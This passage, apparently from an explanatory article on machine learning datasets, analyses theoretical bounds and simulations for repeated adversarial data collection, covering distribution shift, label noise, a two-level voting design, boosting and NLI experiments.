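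A single model with a risk of ε on D₀ can have a risk of up to ε + d on D, or 30% if ε = 0.1 and d = 0.2. After three rounds, the bound is ε² + εd = 0.01 + 0.02 = 3%, again ignoring constants, or 27% with the published constants. The distance d is now multiplied by ε, here 0.1, because later models train on the first model's errors in D and can repeat only a few of them.

In theory, repeated adversarial collection should be especially good for out-of-distribution performance, but this result depends on annotators finding errors in D itself. In the human experiments, workers wrote about the passages they were given, and the models were then tested on other sources. If all three models mishandle a kind of case that never occurs in those passages, no worker will find it, the vote will also be wrong, and the distance will count in full.

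Ben-David and colleagues' bound also includes a term for the combined error of the best single model on both distributions. This term is large when two datasets follow different labeling conventions, because no single model does well on both. Shirali and colleagues set it to zero by assuming that a perfect model exists.

Researchers can estimate a closely related distance without labels by training a classifier to predict which of the two datasets an example came from. If the best classifier does little better than guessing, the datasets are close in this sense.

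### Noisy labels

To study noise, Shirali and colleagues assume that a share δ of the cases have random labels, as might happen when annotators disagree. With two possible labels, every model is wrong on half of these cases. If δ is larger than ε, such cases soon make up much of the training data.

Suppose 10% of cases have random labels and ε = 0.02. The first model is wrong on 5% of all cases because of the random labels and on at most 2% for other reasons. At least 5/7 of its errors, or 71%, are therefore randomly labeled cases, which nobody can learn. If these errors are mixed equally with the original data, the share of randomly labeled cases rises from 10% to at least about 41%.

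The calculation resembles the earlier explanation for the growing share of bad questions in *Beat the AI*, but repetition adds a problem: a model can learn from a valid error and stop making it, while randomly labeled cases keep producing new errors. The guaranteed share falls over time, and the theorem covers only a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Checking labels helps by lowering δ, and the theorem no longer applies once δ falls below ε.

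### A two-level design

Shirali and colleagues then looked for a design that could reduce the error below order ε². In their two-level version, researchers run the three-round loop and treat the vote of its three models as one model. Annotators collect that combined model's errors, which the researchers mix into the starting data for a second three-round loop. They run a third loop the same way, and the three combined models vote. The loops have to run one after another because annotators working on separate loops might find the same errors.

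This takes nine models instead of three and reduces the risk to order ε³. Squaring the risk at each level would have given ε⁴, but Shirali and colleagues proved that the risk can be as high as ε³/2. The table assumes no distance between the distributions.

| Design | Models | Order of risk | ε = 0.1, ignoring constants | ε = 0.1, published bound | ε = 0.01, published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
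| Single model | 1 | ε | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Three rounds | 3 | ε² | 1% | 11% | 0.11% |
| Two levels | 9 | ε³ | 0.1% | 54% | 0.054% |

The published bound for two levels is 543ε³, so it improves on the three-round bound only when ε is below about 2%. It guarantees an error below the simple loop's ε²/8 floor only when ε is below 1/4,344, or 0.023%. Few language datasets have labels that clean. The two-level result is of theoretical interest, but it gives a project with a 10% error rate no reason to train nine models.

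Boosting, an older method from *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990), has no such floor. It also trains three models and lets them vote, but the second model's data is half cases that the first got right and half cases that it got wrong, and the third trains only on cases where the first two disagree. If each model has a risk of α on its own data, the vote has a risk of at most 3α² − 2α³, which is 2.8% for α = 0.1. Applying the procedure recursively lowers this bound to 0.23%, and further repetition lowers it as far as desired. Boosting needs a large supply of correctly labeled cases to filter. In the simple loop, annotators find the errors of one model at a time, and nobody collects the cases on which two models disagree.

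### Simulations

The ε²/8 floor comes from a deliberately unfavorable example, so Shirali and colleagues ran simulations to test whether anything similar happens in ordinary training. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, and a random 50,000 examples from SNLI. For each dataset they trained a small neural network and kept only the examples it labeled correctly, which guaranteed that a network of that design could get them all right. They then ran the loop 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, giving more weight to misclassified examples instead of asking people for new ones.

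On both datasets, the risk of the vote leveled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that were doing well tended to keep doing well, and extra rounds did not turn the poor runs into good ones.

Shirali and colleagues also measured how closely each run resembled their unfavorable example. They calculated how many of the examples that two models in a run both got wrong were also wrong in the vote. On CIFAR-10, this score at round 4 had a correlation of 0.46 with the risk at round 25. On SNLI, the score at round 6 had a correlation of 0.68 with the final risk. The vote's own risk at those rounds did not significantly predict the final result on either dataset. Errors that all the models share therefore seem to be a cause of stalling, though the correlation on CIFAR-10 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

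The networks had 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, compared with hundreds of millions in RoBERTa-large. The simulations also measured risk on the same examples used for training, so they test for forgetting during the loop but not for generalization.

### Why twenty rounds of NLI data kept helping

In the twenty-round NLI experiment, dynamic data kept raising accuracy well past the third round. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what can happen in the worst case. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a later summary from Hardt's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, likewise states only that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

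The error rates in the experiment were also far above the floor of ε²/8. The best RoBERTa model had an error rate of 15.6%. If that is ε, the floor is 0.3%, while people who took the same test had an error rate of 6.8%.

More importantly, Shirali and colleagues assume every distribution is fully known, so ε is the same in every round. In the experiment, each round added only about 350 verified dynamic hypotheses, and a model trained on few examples improves when it gets more. Much of the gain after round three probably came from a fall in ε.

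The training data also differed from what the theory assumes, in ways that may have helped. It probably still included many easier cases, which protect against forgetting, and verification limited the build-up of noise.

Wallace and colleagues stopped at twenty rounds because accuracy on their validation data was starting to level off. This plateau could be the stall the theorem allows, or workers may have been running out of new hypotheses to write for the ten paragraphs. The 50 hypotheses they held out from every round could help distinguish these explanations. If forgetting was the cause, later models should mislabel hypotheses from early rounds that earlier models labeled correctly.

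### What the theory explains about small gains

The theory accounts well for the harm done by training only on a model's errors. If ordinary data makes up a share w of the training mixture, a model with risk ε on the mixture has risk at most ε/w on the ordinary data. This bound is 2ε when half the mixture is ordinary data, and there is no guarantee when none of it is. This fits the drops in SQuAD performance in *Beat the AI*, which disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the SQuAD training set.

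Machine-written data shows a milder version of this effect. In *VAULT*, an earlier version of their automated NLI loop, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa-base on the model's errors, either alone or mixed with SNLI examples. Mixing added 2.1 points on SNLI, 1.8 on ANLI and 2.8 on MultiNLI compared with errors alone. They present mixing as a remedy for forgetting, but even training on errors alone had raised the model's SNLI score by 2.1 points. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the best mixture had four errors for each original example or the reverse. Their 2026 follow-up adds a proof that, under certain assumptions, mixing limits how far the training data drifts from the original.

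The same inequality may explain why one round of collection might do little to improve performance on ordinary tests. After one round, h₁ is guaranteed a risk of at most 2ε on ordinary cases, which is worse than h₀'s ε. The guaranteed improvement comes from the vote, but the human experiments mostly scored single models. Wallace and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the twenty rounds, so they could test whether a vote among those models beats the last model alone.

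The theory cannot show whether adversarial data is better than the same amount of standard data. Shirali and colleagues assume that the risk from standard collection stays at ε however many examples people write, but in practice more standard examples often reduce it. Their results therefore concern how far the adversarial loop can reduce risk, and a project choosing between the two methods still has to compare them by experiment.
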